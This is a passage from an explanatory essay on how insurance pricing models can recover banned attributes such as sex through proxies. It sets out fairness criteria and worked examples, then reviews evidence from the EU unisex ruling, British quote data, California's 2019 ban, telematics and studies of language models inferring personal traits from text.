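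In one of their examples, a low credit score is a sign of risk-taking among people of one race but is unrelated to risk-taking among people of another. An insurer that averages over race will charge everyone with a low score the same, which is too little for the first group and too much for the second. Only a price that uses race could be accurate for both, but the insurer can avoid the problem by leaving credit scores out.

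Lindholm and colleagues would let an insurer keep any permitted factor, provided that the insurer's prices did not depend on inferring the protected attribute. They make no causal assumptions, because inferring sex from other data requires only a statistical association, many associations are accidents of who buys from a particular insurer, and the causal relations among dozens of variables are often poorly understood. Some causes, such as a driver's state of mind, also cannot be observed. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams are subjective and ask whether the judgement involved could introduce more bias.

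The statistical and causal approaches differ less in practice than in theory. Once Côté and colleagues have chosen their factors, they estimate the causal price with the same averaging formula that Lindholm and colleagues proposed. The main difference is in how the approaches treat factors such as a postcode that predicts claims for unknown reasons. An insurer with the right data can use the statistical approach alone to find out whether the postcode stands in for race. But deciding whether a postcode with no known effect on accidents should affect the price at all requires a causal account.

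### Comparing groups

Another approach is to compare how whole groups fare, regardless of how the insurer reached its prices. Computer scientists commonly use three criteria of group fairness:

- **Statistical parity:** prices have the same distribution in every group. If 10% of men pay more than £1,000, so do 10% of women.
- **Equalized odds:** among people who turn out to have the same claims, prices have the same distribution in every group.
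- **Predictive parity:** among people who pay the same price, claims have the same distribution in every group.

Baumann and Loi propose that people who pay the same premium should have the same average claims. This is a weaker version of predictive parity because it compares only averages.

A price without proxying can fail to meet any of these criteria. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) constructed an example of this in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*. Each customer has two permitted characteristics, X1 and X2, and a banned attribute, D. All three follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. X1 and X2 are unrelated to each other, but D has a correlation of 0.1 with X1 and 0.9 with X2.

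A customer's expected claims equal X1, measured relative to some average, so a negative number means below-average claims. Actual claims vary around X1 with variance 1 + X2², so X2 affects how unpredictable claims are but not their average. Once the insurer knows X1 and X2, D adds no information about claims. The best price is therefore X1 whether or not the insurer has data on D, and there is no proxying to remove.

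This price fails statistical parity because X1 is slightly correlated with D. Customers pay 0.1 more on average if their D is one unit above the mean.

The price fails predictive parity because the variance of customers' claims differs with D even when they pay the same price. Among customers who pay 0, the paper's formulas give a variance of 1.18 for those with a D of 0 and 4.49 for those with a D of 2. Both groups have the same expected claims, so the price meets Baumann and Loi's weaker version of predictive parity. Customers with a D of 2 would lose out only if the insurer also charged for uncertainty, and Lindholm and colleagues note that such a charge could bring discrimination back into an otherwise acceptable price.

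Equalized odds fails for the same reason. Prices have a variance of 0.604 among all customers whose claims are exactly 0, but 0.520 among those who also have a D of 0. The second group's claims are less erratic, so a claim of 0 is stronger evidence that their price was close to 0.

Lindholm and colleagues also set out which criteria they expect the same price to meet if the correlations change:

| Correlation of X1 with D | Correlation of X2 with D | Statistical parity | Equalized odds | Predictive parity |
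|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Positive | None | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| None | Positive | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| None | None | Holds | Holds | Holds |

The price is X1 in every row and never involves proxying. Only the mix of customers changes, and that can differ between insurers. Under a rule requiring statistical parity, an insurer whose customers showed no correlation between X1 and D could price by X1, while a competitor with a correlation of 0.1 could not. Lindholm and colleagues argue that this would distort the market and conflict with the Commission's guidelines, which allow insurers to use true risk factors.

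The competitor could comply without charging everyone the same price, although they say it could not. A price of 0.99 × X1 − 0.11 × X2 has no correlation with D, satisfies statistical parity and stays very close to X1. It includes a discount for X2, which has no effect on expected claims and is useful only because it reveals D. The insurer would meet the group criterion by using a permitted characteristic as a proxy for the banned attribute.

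## How a pricing model recovers an attribute it was not given

An insurer can go on charging for sex after deleting it from its data, even if nobody at the company wants to know which customers are men. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The banned attribute helps to predict claims even among customers whose permitted data are the same.
2. The permitted data carry some information about the attribute.
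3. A model trained to predict claims uses that information.
4. Deleting the attribute therefore leaves part of its effect in prices.

The insurer trains the model on past customers' permitted data and claim costs. If customers with large engines cost more, the model predicts higher costs for large engines. The training procedure does not test whether the engines or the drivers cause the higher costs.

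### Two prices

Lindholm and colleagues express the argument in two formulas. Y is a customer's claims cost, X is the permitted data and D is the banned attribute. The best-estimate price is the expected claims cost given all the data, including the banned attribute:

μ(X, D) = E[Y | X, D]

E means the expected value, or long-run average, and the vertical bar means "given". For a 40-year-old man whose car has a small engine, μ(X, D) is the average claims cost of 40-year-old men with small-engined cars. This price is called "best" because no other price based on the same data has a smaller average squared error.

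The unawareness price, μ(X) = E[Y | X], is the expected claims cost given permitted data alone. A model produces this price when the insurer simply deletes the attribute. It is also a weighted average of best-estimate prices:

μ(X) = Σ μ(X, d) P(d | X)

Here d stands for each possible value of the attribute, such as male or female, and P(d | X) is the proportion of customers with permitted data X who have that value. Σ means adding up the products. If three-quarters of 40-year-old customers whose cars have large engines are men, the price for that group is three-quarters of the male price plus one-quarter of the female price.

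The insurer never has to record anyone's sex or calculate P(d | X), the probability of each sex given the permitted data. These probabilities still act as weights in the price, because men and women made up those proportions of past customers with the same permitted data. In *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices* (2022), Lindholm, Richman and colleagues identify this link between the permitted data and the protected attribute as the problem, since broad permitted data may make the attribute easy to infer. Their remedy, the discrimination-free price, uses the same weights for every customer.

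### An engine that reveals only the driver's sex

Suppose an insurer covers equal numbers of men and women, and men cost £600 a year to insure while women cost £400. Engine size has no effect of its own on cost, unlike in the earlier example, so a man costs £600 whatever he drives. But 80% of men and only 20% of women drive cars with large engines.

Out of 100 men and 100 women, 80 men and 20 women have large engines. Their average cost is £560. The 20 men and 80 women with small engines cost £440 on average. An insurer that deletes sex charges those amounts:

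| Customers | Number | Best-estimate price | Unawareness price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, large engine | 80 | £600 | £560 |
| Men, small engine | 20 | £600 | £440 |
| Women, large engine | 20 | £400 | £560 |
| Women, small engine | 80 | £400 | £440 |

The average man now pays £536 and the average woman £464. The gap has fallen from £200 to £72, so 36% of the original gap remains. This fraction is the proxied share, the part of the price gap caused by the banned attribute that remains after the ban because permitted data reveal the attribute.

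The red and blue cars in Oxera's example also had a proxied share of 36%, because the mix of men and women was the same.

### How much of the gap survives

The proxied share follows a simple rule if the attribute adds the same amount to every customer's expected claims. Let D be 1 for men and 0 for women, and let β be the amount that being a man adds. The best-estimate price is then g(X) + βD, where g(X) depends only on permitted data. The unawareness price is g(X) + βp, where p = P(D = 1 | X) is the proportion of men among customers with the same permitted data.

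Before the ban, only men paid β, the extra charge for being male. After the ban, each customer pays a fraction p of that charge. A customer with a large engine, for example, pays 80% of it regardless of sex.

The proxied share is therefore the average p among men minus the average p among women. With the engines, those averages are 0.68 and 0.32, and the difference is 0.36. In general, the difference equals

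Var(P(D = 1 | X)) / Var(D)

where Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The proof takes three steps:

- Let π be the proportion of men among all customers. A fraction p of the customers with a given p are men, so the average p among men is E[p²] / π.
- By the same reasoning, the average p among women is (π − E[p²]) / (1 − π).
- Subtracting the second from the first gives (E[p²] − π²) / (π(1 − π)). The top is the variance of p, because p averages π. The bottom is the variance of D.

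In the example, p is 0.8 for half the customers and 0.2 for the other half, so its variance is 0.09. The variance of D is 0.25, and 0.09 divided by 0.25 is 0.36.

This ratio, called R², is the fraction of the attribute's variance that the permitted data explain. It is 0 if the data contain no information about sex and 1 if they determine it with certainty.

The proxied share is usually well below the accuracy of guessing the attribute. Guessing that every driver whose car has a large engine is a man, and that every other driver is a woman, would be right 80% of the time, but only 36% of the gap remains. When the two groups are the same size and the guesses are equally accurate for both, an accuracy of *a* gives a proxied share of (2*a* − 1)². Accuracy of 90% gives 64%, 95% gives 81%, and 99% gives 96%.

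Accuracy is even less informative when the attribute is rare. The life insurer described earlier, which had a poor proxy for a gene variant, classified 80% of its customers correctly, the same as in the engine example, but its proxied share was only 14%. Since only a fifth of its customers were carriers, it could have reached the same accuracy by classifying everyone as a non-carrier, which would have given a proxied share of zero.

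The rule covers only what the attribute adds to the permitted data. If men also drive further than women, and mileage is permitted, the resulting difference in g(X) stays in the price and does not count as proxying.

It also assumes that the attribute matters equally for everyone. Suppose sex affects claims only among young drivers, half of whom are men, but the insurer can infer sex from the permitted data only for older drivers. R² could then be quite high while the proxied share was zero, because the insurer can infer sex only for drivers whose claims don't depend on it.

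### The regression version

Proxying changes the coefficients in an insurer's regression model, the numbers the model estimates for each factor. Suppose expected claims are a + bX + βD, where X is 1 for a large engine and 0 for a small one, and D is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. If the insurer leaves out D, the coefficient on engine size changes from b to b + βδ, where δ is the proportion of men among drivers with large engines minus the proportion among drivers with small ones.

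In the example, b is zero, β is £200 and δ is 0.6, so the model adds £120 for a large engine, the difference between £560 and £440. This £120 is the omitted variable bias described earlier.

The £120 is a biased estimate of the effect of large engines on claims, but it is a correct forecast because drivers of cars with large engines do cost £120 more on average. An insurer that tests its model only by how well it predicts claims will therefore find nothing wrong. Competition also discourages the insurer from removing the charge voluntarily.

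With many permitted factors, the proxied share in a linear model is the R² of a linear regression that predicts the banned attribute from those factors. Adding a factor can raise that R² but cannot lower it.

### More data and more flexible models

Suppose the insurer collects more clues like engine size. Each applies to 80% of men and 20% of women, and none has any effect on claims. Among people of the same sex, the clues are unrelated to one another. A model that combines them correctly gives these results:

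| Number of clues | Proxied share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 4 | 74% |
| 5 | 81% |

Real clues overlap, so each new one usually adds less than this. But the table also illustrates why removing the most obvious proxy may not help much. An insurer that gives up one of five clues still has a proxied share of 74%. Prince and Schwarcz make the same point about genetic tests, noting that a model without test results or family history can use television viewing, spending and location instead.

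A more flexible model can find proxies in data that the insurer already has. Suppose men drive 80% of red hatchbacks and blue saloons, women drive 80% of blue hatchbacks and red saloons, and all four kinds of car are equally common. Men then drive half of the red cars and half of the hatchbacks, so neither colour nor body style alone predicts the driver's sex. The proxied share is therefore zero for a model that adds a charge for colour to a charge for body style, but 36% for one that can price each combination separately.

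An actuary could put that combination into an ordinary regression by hand, but would first have to suspect that it mattered. Machine-learning methods such as decision trees and neural networks search through combinations automatically.

More data, such as readings from telematics devices, can also reduce proxying. Suppose the motor insurer in the engine example installs these devices and finds that harder braking accounts for £150 of the £200 difference between men and women. Suppose the new data also help to reveal drivers' sex, which raises the proxied share to 64%. That share now applies only to the remaining £50, so the proxied amount falls from £72 to £32.

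The average man would nevertheless pay £182 more than the average woman, £150 of it for braking and £32 for proxying. Before the insurer installed the devices, he paid only £72 more. This is progress if the ban was intended to stop insurers from stereotyping careful men, but it undoes, by means the ban permits, most of what the ban had achieved if the aim was to spread costs between the sexes.

### Mortgage lending

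If the price gap between groups widens after an insurer or lender adopts a better model, proxying may therefore not be the cause. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues tried to separate the two possibilities by comparing traditional and machine-learning models that predict default on US mortgages.

"Predictably Unequal?" distinguishes two ways a better model can affect racial groups differently. Through "triangulation", the model uses permitted data to reconstruct race. Through "flexibility", it captures relationships between permitted data and loan default that a simpler model misses.

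For example, the risk of loan default might rise slowly as income falls, then sharply below a certain level. A model that fits a straight line will underestimate the risk of the poorest borrowers. A flexible model will correct this and raise their interest rates. If a disproportionate number of them are Black, the average rate for Black borrowers will rise, even if race does not predict default among people with the same income.

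A flexible pricing model may predict better than a simpler one because it reconstructs race from other data or because it finds other patterns. A researcher can distinguish these explanations by giving race to the simpler model. If the flexible model still predicts better, the remaining improvement cannot come from reconstructing race, because the simpler model already has that information.

Fuster and colleagues report that a machine-learning model estimated a lower risk of default than the older model did for about 65% of White non-Hispanic and Asian borrowers, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers. When they simulated the interest rates that lenders would charge, machine learning widened the disparities between groups. They attributed this mainly to the model's flexibility.

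This is good evidence against assuming that every racial disparity in a machine-learning model arises because the model has inferred race. It is weaker evidence about insurers with much richer data, because conventional mortgage records contain far fewer clues to a person's race than shopping histories or social media posts do.

### What language models can infer from text

Text has probably become the most revealing kind of permitted data. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive study of how well language models infer personal attributes from what people write. It found that anonymising the text was not an effective defence.

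Even a small model can pick up signals of personal attributes in text. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) describes an experiment that converted Reddit comments into lists of numbers and trained simple classifiers on them. The classifiers often beat a naive guess about the writer's gender, country of origin or personality type, though this depended on the topic. An insurer that fed text into a pricing model would convert it into numbers in much the same way, and those numbers would contain the same signals.

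Models can infer more about a person from a longer history. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model methods on 93,591 real comments by 208 Reddit users, after removing comments in which people directly disclosed their age or sex. The paper's own method, which links each inference to particular posts, was right about age for 80.8% of users and about sex for 88.5%. An older method that gives the model a user's whole history at once scored 93.8% for sex, but it failed on seven users whose histories were too long.

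If half the users were men and mistakes were equally common for both sexes, 88.5% accuracy would correspond to a proxied share of about 59%, and 93.8% accuracy to about 77%. These figures may well be out of date, because Khan and colleagues ran every method on GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

The clues were also concentrated in a few posts. The posts that GraphProfiler cited as evidence made up about 3% of a typical user's history. Removing them reduced its success much more than removing the same number at random, so a customer who wanted to hide a trait might not have to delete very much, though it would be hard to know which posts to delete.

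Conversations with chatbots contain similar information. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports a test in which a model inferred traits from 240 synthetic conversations. Its first guess was right for 76.5% of the traits it inferred, and for 80.4% of the demographic and socioeconomic ones. On average, though, it inferred only 43% of the possible traits from a conversation, and synthetic conversations may contain clearer clues than real ones.

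Even recent models can fail to identify who wrote a short text, particularly when people do not write as others expect. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three short exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each to its writer: a male aged 17, a woman aged 28 or a man aged 45. Lee chose the answers because the youngest writer sounded the most formal and the oldest the most casual.

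Claude Fable 5 matched 94% of the answers correctly, but three of the six models scored between 23% and 35%, where guessing would score 33%. Without a list of ages to choose from, even the best model estimated the 17-year-old's age to within about three years only a third of the time. For five of the six models, stated confidence did not rise with accuracy.

The three answers suggest that if an insurer priced by inferred age, such mistakes would harm people who write unlike others their age, because the model would put them in the wrong age group. Three answers are too few to show how often this happens.

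None of these studies involved insurance claims. They support the second premise, that permitted data can carry information about a banned attribute. An inferred trait affects the premium only if the insurer is allowed to use the text and the trait helps predict claims.

### Is proxying "virtually inevitable"?

Prince and Schwarcz argue that proxy discrimination by AI is "virtually inevitable" when a law bans using a directly predictive trait, meaning one that contains predictive information the model's permitted data cannot capture more directly. Their claim therefore assumes the first premise and relies on large datasets and powerful models for the other two.

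**The attribute adds nothing.** The first premise fails when permitted data already contain everything the attribute could reveal about expected claims, as telematics data might for sex. Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026) note in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* that the unawareness price then equals the discrimination-free price, so deleting the attribute is enough.

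**The permitted data are unrelated to the attribute.** The second premise fails if the proportion of people with the attribute is the same for every combination of values in the permitted data. That is unlikely to be exactly true of a dataset with hundreds of variables, but it can be close to true when the law allows very few. For example, a US health insurer can use only a handful of factors, such as age and location, which are of little help in inferring a customer's sex. Some attributes are also hard to infer from other data. A person who carries a gene variant but has no symptoms, affected relatives or test result may be indistinguishable from someone without it.

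**The model doesn't use the information.** The third premise fails if the model is too simple, as with the red hatchbacks, or if the insurer has too few claims to learn from. Claims vary widely between similar customers. If the standard deviation of claims is £3,000, an insurer needs about 5,000 customers with each engine size before a £120 difference is twice the typical error due to chance. A £12 difference would require about 500,000 of each. Many machine-learning methods also shrink or ignore weak patterns to avoid fitting noise, so a weak proxy may not affect a small insurer's prices.

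Prince and Schwarcz are therefore probably right that some proxying will occur when large insurers have rich data and nothing else can replace the banned attribute, because some association almost always exists. But the effect on customers' premiums depends on how much proxying occurs, which their claim does not address. If sex adds £200 to expected claims and has a correlation of 0.1 with the only permitted factor, £2 of the gap remains in premiums. If the correlation is 0.9, £162 remains.

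## What happened to prices when insurers could no longer use sex

European motor insurance is a good place to measure how much other data acts as a proxy for sex in pricing. A court ruling ended the use of sex in pricing on a single date, and price-comparison websites record the quotes that men and women receive.

Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged the exemption that let insurers use sex if statistics justified it. Belgium's Constitutional Court referred the question to the European Court of Justice. On 1 March 2011 the European court struck down the exemption, Article 5(2) of the 2004 directive, according to a law firm's note of the same day, RPC's *Equal treatment means just that* (2011). According to Gil-Bazo's *Did Europe increase the price of insurance for women?* (2016), the court reasoned that the exemption risked letting insurers discriminate indefinitely, which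 conflicted with the articles of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights that prohibit sex discrimination and require equality between men and women.

The court gave insurers 21 months, until 21 December 2012, to change their prices (European Commission 2012). Insurers in some countries had less to change. All 27 member states had used the exemption for life insurance and annuities, but nine already required unisex prices in some other lines, most often motor (Society of Actuaries 2012).

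The ruling still allowed insurers to use true risk factors that correlate with sex, and it did not set the common price for men and women. In April 2016 the British justice secretary, Michael Gove, said the court had used the Charter "to increase the price of insurance for women". Gil-Bazo replied that insurers could also have complied by lowering men's premiums.

### A simulation with German contracts

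*How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?* (Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler, 2014) estimated how much of the difference between men's and women's premiums would remain after the ban. It used one German motor insurer's 2011 contracts, which predate the ban and covered 24,571 men and 13,140 women. The study was limited to compulsory liability cover and to contracts with a single permitted driver, so that the policyholder's sex was also the driver's.

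The average man paid €470 a year and the average woman €457. That small difference concealed much larger ones at particular ages. When the researchers compared men and women with the same type of car, engine power, mileage, region, claims record and other rating factors, they found these differences:

| Age | Women's premium compared with similar men's |
|---|---|
| 17–20 | €85 lower |
| 21–25 | €129 lower |
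| 26–30 | €9 lower |
| 41–45 | €8 higher |
| 71–75 | €37 higher |

The first premise of the argument about reconstruction is that the attribute adds to what permitted data predict. If this insurer's prices reflected its claims, sex added a lot for young drivers, where men had higher predicted claims, almost nothing for middle-aged drivers, and something for older drivers, where women had higher predicted claims. A ban on using sex would therefore help young men and old women.

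Aseervatham and colleagues then compared three pricing models. The full model reproduced the insurer's existing prices from all its rating factors, including sex. The deletion model dropped sex and re-estimated the other factors' effects, which gives the unawareness price. The researchers expected insurers to choose this model because it predicts better than other unisex methods. The benchmark model kept the permitted factors' effects from the full model and averaged over sex, so those factors could not pick up the effect of sex. Any difference between the deletion model and the benchmark is due to proxying.

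The deletion model and the benchmark gave almost identical prices for drivers in the middle age groups. Prices differed for the youngest and oldest drivers, and most of all for young women, who would pay significantly less under the deletion model because proxying would preserve part of their old discount.

The likely reason is that young men and young women drive different cars. Among drivers aged 21 to 25, men's cars averaged 78 kilowatts of engine power and women's averaged 59. The correlation between sex and engine power in that age group was 0.31, the highest found between sex and any rating factor. Under the R² rule, engine power alone can therefore preserve about 9% of the gap, or €12 of the €129, if the insurer prices engine power separately for that age group. Other factors would add to this, such as the car's age, since young men's cars were about two years older than young women's.

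Leaving sex out of the model of the insurer's prices lowered the adjusted R², the share of the variation in prices that the model explains, only from 0.839 to 0.836. Aseervatham and colleagues suggest that other variables then accounted for the effect of sex. But only about 3% of the men and 8% of the women were under 26, the ages at which sex mattered most, so a model could lose all its information about sex and still fit the whole portfolio almost as well.

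The study also used artificial data with varying correlations between a permitted factor and the banned attribute. At a correlation of 0.6, about 30% of the original gap remained, close to the 36% that the R² rule predicts. Proxying was weak in the German portfolio because the correlations were low. An insurer with data more strongly correlated with sex could preserve much more of the gap.

These prices are all simulated, and the study did not examine what the insurer charged after December 2012. It used premiums instead of claims because one year of claims was too little data to recover the insurer's pricing model. The figures for the youngest drivers are especially uncertain, since the portfolio included fewer than 150 people aged 17 to 20. The benchmark averages over the actual mix of men and women within each age group, so age can still act as a proxy for sex.

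### British quotes after the ban

The longest record of actual quotes comes from Britain, where the comparison website Confused.com publishes an index with the consultancy WTW, formerly Towers Watson. The index uses more than six million quotes a quarter and averages the five best that the website receives (*Car insurance price index*, 2026).

The gap between average car insurance quotes for men and women aged 17 to 20 shrank by 71% in a year, from £1,718 in the second quarter of 2012 to £498 in the same quarter of 2013. Insurance Age's *Average car insurance price difference between sexes just £27* reported that the average for men fell from £3,596 to £2,493, while the average for women rose from £1,878 to £1,995.

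Uswitch, another comparison website, found a similar change over a much shorter period. *One month on from EU gender ruling* (2013) compared its quotes from before 13 December 2012 with those from after 21 December. At ages 17 and 18, the average quote for women rose from £1,307 to £1,965, while the average for men fell from £2,298 to £2,191. The gap narrowed by 77%, from £991 to £226.

These figures put a rough upper limit on the proxied share. The remaining gap includes any proxying, but also any difference due to young men driving further or having worse records. The proxied share therefore cannot exceed the share of the whole gap that survived, which was 23% in Uswitch's data and 29% in the index, unless young men's permitted data made them cheaper to insure than young women. This limit also assumes that the earlier prices reflected costs and that similar people asked for quotes before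 and after the ban.

Insurers may have overcorrected at first. In the last quarter of 2013, men's quotes rose by 0.9% while women's fell by 3.2%, according to Insurance Times' *And the gender gap gets narrower despite premium increases for males*. Karl Murphy of Towers Watson said that men were no longer benefiting from the correction insurers had made immediately after the ban, and that most insurers were now confident enough in their gender-neutral prices to start pricing more selectively.

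The gap between men's and women's prices across all ages then widened for years. It was £27 in the first quarter of 2013, according to Actuarial Post's *Young female drivers hardest hit by EU gender directive*, and £101 by the end of 2016, according to Insurance Post's *Men paying more than women for car insurance despite EU gender directive*. In September 2026, Confused.com's *Has car insurance gone up?* (2026) put the average quote at £764 for men and £628 for women, a gap of £136.

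On the Confused.com index, the gap between men's and women's premiums almost quadrupled after the EU gender ruling, from £27 to £101. The Guardian's *How an EU gender equality ruling widened inequality* (2017) said that men had "seen a four-fold rise in premiums" since the ruling, but men's premiums had risen far less than that.

The £27 gap is also a misleading starting point because it dates from after the ban took effect. In March 2011 the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (2011) quoted index averages of £728 for men and £655 for women, a gap of £73. Claims Journal's *Female Drivers in the UK Still Benefit From Lower Car Insurance Premiums* (2012) reports that a different website, MoneySupermarket, found a gap of £111 in October 2012. So the gap narrowed when the ban began and widened later.

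Percentages allow a fairer comparison over so many years. The 2026 figures for young drivers in this table come from *Car insurance for women* (2026), another Confused.com page:

| Drivers | Date | Men | Women | How much more men paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | Early 2011 | £728 | £655 | 11% |
| All ages | September 2026 | £764 | £628 | 22% |
| 17–20 | Second quarter of 2012 | £3,596 | £1,878 | 91% |
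| 17–20 | Second quarter of 2013 | £2,493 | £1,995 | 25% |
| 17–20 | March–May 2026 | £2,076 | £1,416 | 47% |

The price difference between young men and young women is about half what it was before the ban, but the difference across all ages is larger than it was in 2011. Better proxies for sex, more accurate pricing of convictions and expensive cars, or a change in who uses Confused.com could explain the increase. Confused.com attributes the gap to differences in driving history, claims, mileage, occupation and type of car. That may be correct, but those factors could still act as proxies, because what insurers charge for them can include part of the effect of sex.

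*Mr, Mrs, Miss or Ms*, an article by the British consumer organisation Which?, gives average quotes by title and age from the comparison site Quotezone for early 2025. At 40, customers who chose "Mr" received quotes averaging £918, compared with £694 to £787 for the three female titles. At 50, "Miss" averaged £699 and "Mr" £650, although Which? describes the quotes for "Mr" as consistently higher. These comparisons hold age constant, but the customers still differed in their cars, mileage and driving records.

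#### Direct use and occupation

A researcher can test whether an insurer still uses sex directly by requesting quotes for two invented drivers who differ only in sex. Fabris and colleagues did this in Italy in 2020 on a popular comparison website. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes how they used about 2,000 driver profiles and collected quotes from nine companies. They found that sex and birthplace still influenced quotes despite the rules against discrimination, according to *Testing software for non-discrimination* (2025), a follow-up to their audit. For example, drivers born in Laos were quoted up to €1,000 more than similar drivers born in Milan.

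An audit can compare quotes for two invented drivers who differ only in sex. If the quotes differ, some company involved in producing them is using sex itself. This test cannot detect the use of proxies, because an insurer that no longer uses sex directly will give both drivers the same quote.

British commentators worried most about occupation as a proxy for sex. After the ban, the motoring organisation AA published figures suggesting that insurers were giving more weight to occupation and other factors. The credit-rating agency Fitch disagreed that insurers were using occupation to infer sex. In Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance*, Fitch argues that a person's job gives an insurer useful information about driving habits and lifestyle, and cites a 2011 Confused.com survey in which insurers did not appear to use occupation as a proxy for sex. But insurers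 could still use sex itself in 2011, so they had little reason to look for a proxy, and the survey does not show how they priced occupation after the ban.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Before the ban, most forecasts focused on young women:

- In the 2010 study that British insurers commissioned, Oxera predicted that young women's motor premiums would rise by up to 25% on average, a figure it repeated in Oxera's *Gender in insurance pricing* (2010).
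- In March 2011 Duncan Anderson, a motor insurance actuary whom the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries quoted, expected rises of around 40% for women aged 17 to 20 if insurers charged both sexes the same. He expected much larger rises if they simply moved women to men's rates.
- Oxera's *Gender and insurance* (2011), which covered several European countries, predicted an average rise of 11% or more for women aged 20.
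- The British Treasury expected premiums for men aged 17 to 25 to fall by 9%, according to Insurance Times' *Treasury report says fall in premiums for young males could encourage riskier* driving.

All four got the direction right, but their accuracy about the amount depends on the period and the age group. Canadian Underwriter's *Gender neutral pricing in EU results in 32% increase in premiums* (2013) reported that quotes for women aged 17 to 20 rose by 32% in the six months around the ban. Uswitch found a rise of 50% at ages 17 and 18, 13% at ages 19 to 21, and 7% at ages 22 to 25. A forecast of 25% for "young women" was therefore too low for new drivers and too high for women a few years older.

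Over a full year, falling prices across the market hid much of the effect. Gil-Bazo cites a study by the comparison site GoCompare of seven million quotes between November 2012 and November 2013, in which women's premiums fell by £59 overall. Premiums rose only for women aged 17 to 20, by £9. The study is evidence against Gove's claim that women in general now paid more, but it does not show the ban's effect, because women's premiums might have fallen further without it.

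Comparing young women's quotes with those of other drivers gives a better measure. In the year to early 2013, young women's quotes rose by 20.7% while the average quote for all drivers fell by 9.8%, so their quotes rose by about 34% relative to the average. This is close to Anderson's forecast of 40%, but he had assumed that insurers would charge young men and women the same, and a gap of £592 remained between them.

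Oxera had also warned that insurers might add a safety margin to the common price. The average British quote fell from £816 in early 2012 to £736 a year later and £644 at the end of 2013. Insurers may still have added a margin, since other things were changing too. Cannon, Cipriani and Bazar-Rosen (2016) note in *More for less?* that a long-anticipated reform of personal injury law, meant to reduce legal costs and fraudulent claims, took effect in April 2013.

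Some evidence from elsewhere supports the warning. Aseervatham and colleagues cite Oxera's finding that unisex motor premiums in Belgium and the Netherlands were higher than the weighted average of the separate prices for men and women. They also cite studies from the 1980s that reported higher motor premiums after Michigan and Montana adopted unisex pricing. In Britain, any margin was too small to stop prices from falling.

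### California's 2019 ban

Since 1 January 2019, California has banned motor insurers from using sex to set prices. Many of its insurers must publish their pricing rules, so researchers can look for the use of proxies for sex in the rules as well as in what people pay.

Consumer groups disagreed about who would benefit. United Policyholders' *Gender can no longer be used to calculate auto insurance rates* predicted cheaper cover for young men at the expense of young women, with a difference of as much as $500. In Route Fifty's *California Now Prohibits Use of Gender in Determining Auto Insurance Rates* (2019), the consumer advocate Douglas Heller reported that many women across the country had been paying hundreds of dollars more than men. Both could be right if, as in Germany, which sex pays more depends on age. The state's insurance commissioner expected no insurer to make more money overall.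 The Consumer Federation of America (2019) pointed out that the ban also settled how to price drivers with non-binary licences, an option that California introduced on the same day.

Demirci (2022), in the preliminary draft *Gender-Neutral Pricing and Statistical Discrimination*, examined the ban's effect using data on motor insurance spending from a national household survey for 2010 to 2020, with 15,509 observations in California. Before the ban, the gap in spending between men and women was about 12 percentage points larger among drivers under 25 than among older drivers, after adjustment for car model, age, marital status and other characteristics. The ban cut that extra gap by about 6 points, or half.

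Demirci also compared young Californians with young people in states that still allowed insurers to use sex. The gap fell by about 4 points after adjustment for other characteristics, but by only about 1 point without it. The smaller fall could easily have been due to chance, so this comparison is less convincing than the first.

An insurer that no longer uses sex charges the same price to any two drivers with the same permitted data, even if that data closely predicts sex. The half of the price difference between men and women that remained must therefore come largely from things the adjustment missed, such as mileage, driving records or the amount of cover people bought, or from insurers that were slow to comply. It should not be read as an estimate of the share that insurers preserved through proxies for sex.

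Better evidence of proxying comes from the insurers' filings, which list the score that each characteristic adds to a customer's price. Demirci used a national travel survey to find characteristics that predict being a man under 25, such as owning certain pickup trucks. In filings from 2015 to 2020, insurers rated the cars associated with young men as about 7% riskier than cars that appealed equally to other groups. After the ban, the difference rose to about 14%.

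This matches the third premise's prediction that a model that can no longer use a banned attribute will give more weight to permitted data that carry the same information. The household survey also supports this. Insurance for Californian pickup owners became about 9% more expensive after the ban, while the price for gender-neutral cars showed no significant change. Single drivers had paid about 11% more than others, and that difference barely changed, so insurers do not seem to have used marital status as a substitute for sex.

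The surcharge also applied to people who had never been charged young men's rates. If an insurer raises the score for all pickups because young men often drive them, a 50-year-old woman with a pickup and a clean record pays more. An insurer could avoid this by raising the score only for young owners. That would predict claims better, but it would also make the pickup a more precise proxy for sex.

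These results could have other explanations. Repairs or thefts may have made pickups more expensive to insure in those years, and the price estimate compares pickup owners with other Californians, not with pickup owners in states without a ban. Demirci's best models also explained only 16% of the variation in who was a man under 25. Age was one of the predictors, so some of that 16% comes from identifying who was young, and the figure probably overstates how well the data could separate young men from young women. The second premise, that permitted data carry information about sex, holds in California as in Germany, but ordinary rating factors carry only limited information about it.

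### What telematics changes

Telematics devices and phone apps give insurers much richer data, including how far, when and how a person drives. When the European ban took effect, Confused.com's head of car insurance recommended telematics to careful drivers who wanted a discount, whatever their age or sex. According to *Has car insurance gone up?*, many young British drivers were choosing telematics policies by 2026.

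Driving data may help an insurer to infer sex, but the first premise fails if sex adds nothing once the insurer has those data. Some evidence suggests that this can happen. *Synthetic Dataset Generation of Driver Telematics* (2021) lists a 2016 study of 8,198 drivers which found that sex became irrelevant once researchers had telematics data. *Cost-sensitive Multi-class AdaBoost for Understanding Driving Behavior with Telematics* (2020) found that sex did little to predict accident frequency in a model that included driving data. But the paper also warned that men and women in its data might not have differed to begin with, so its result is weak evidence that driving data made sex redundant.

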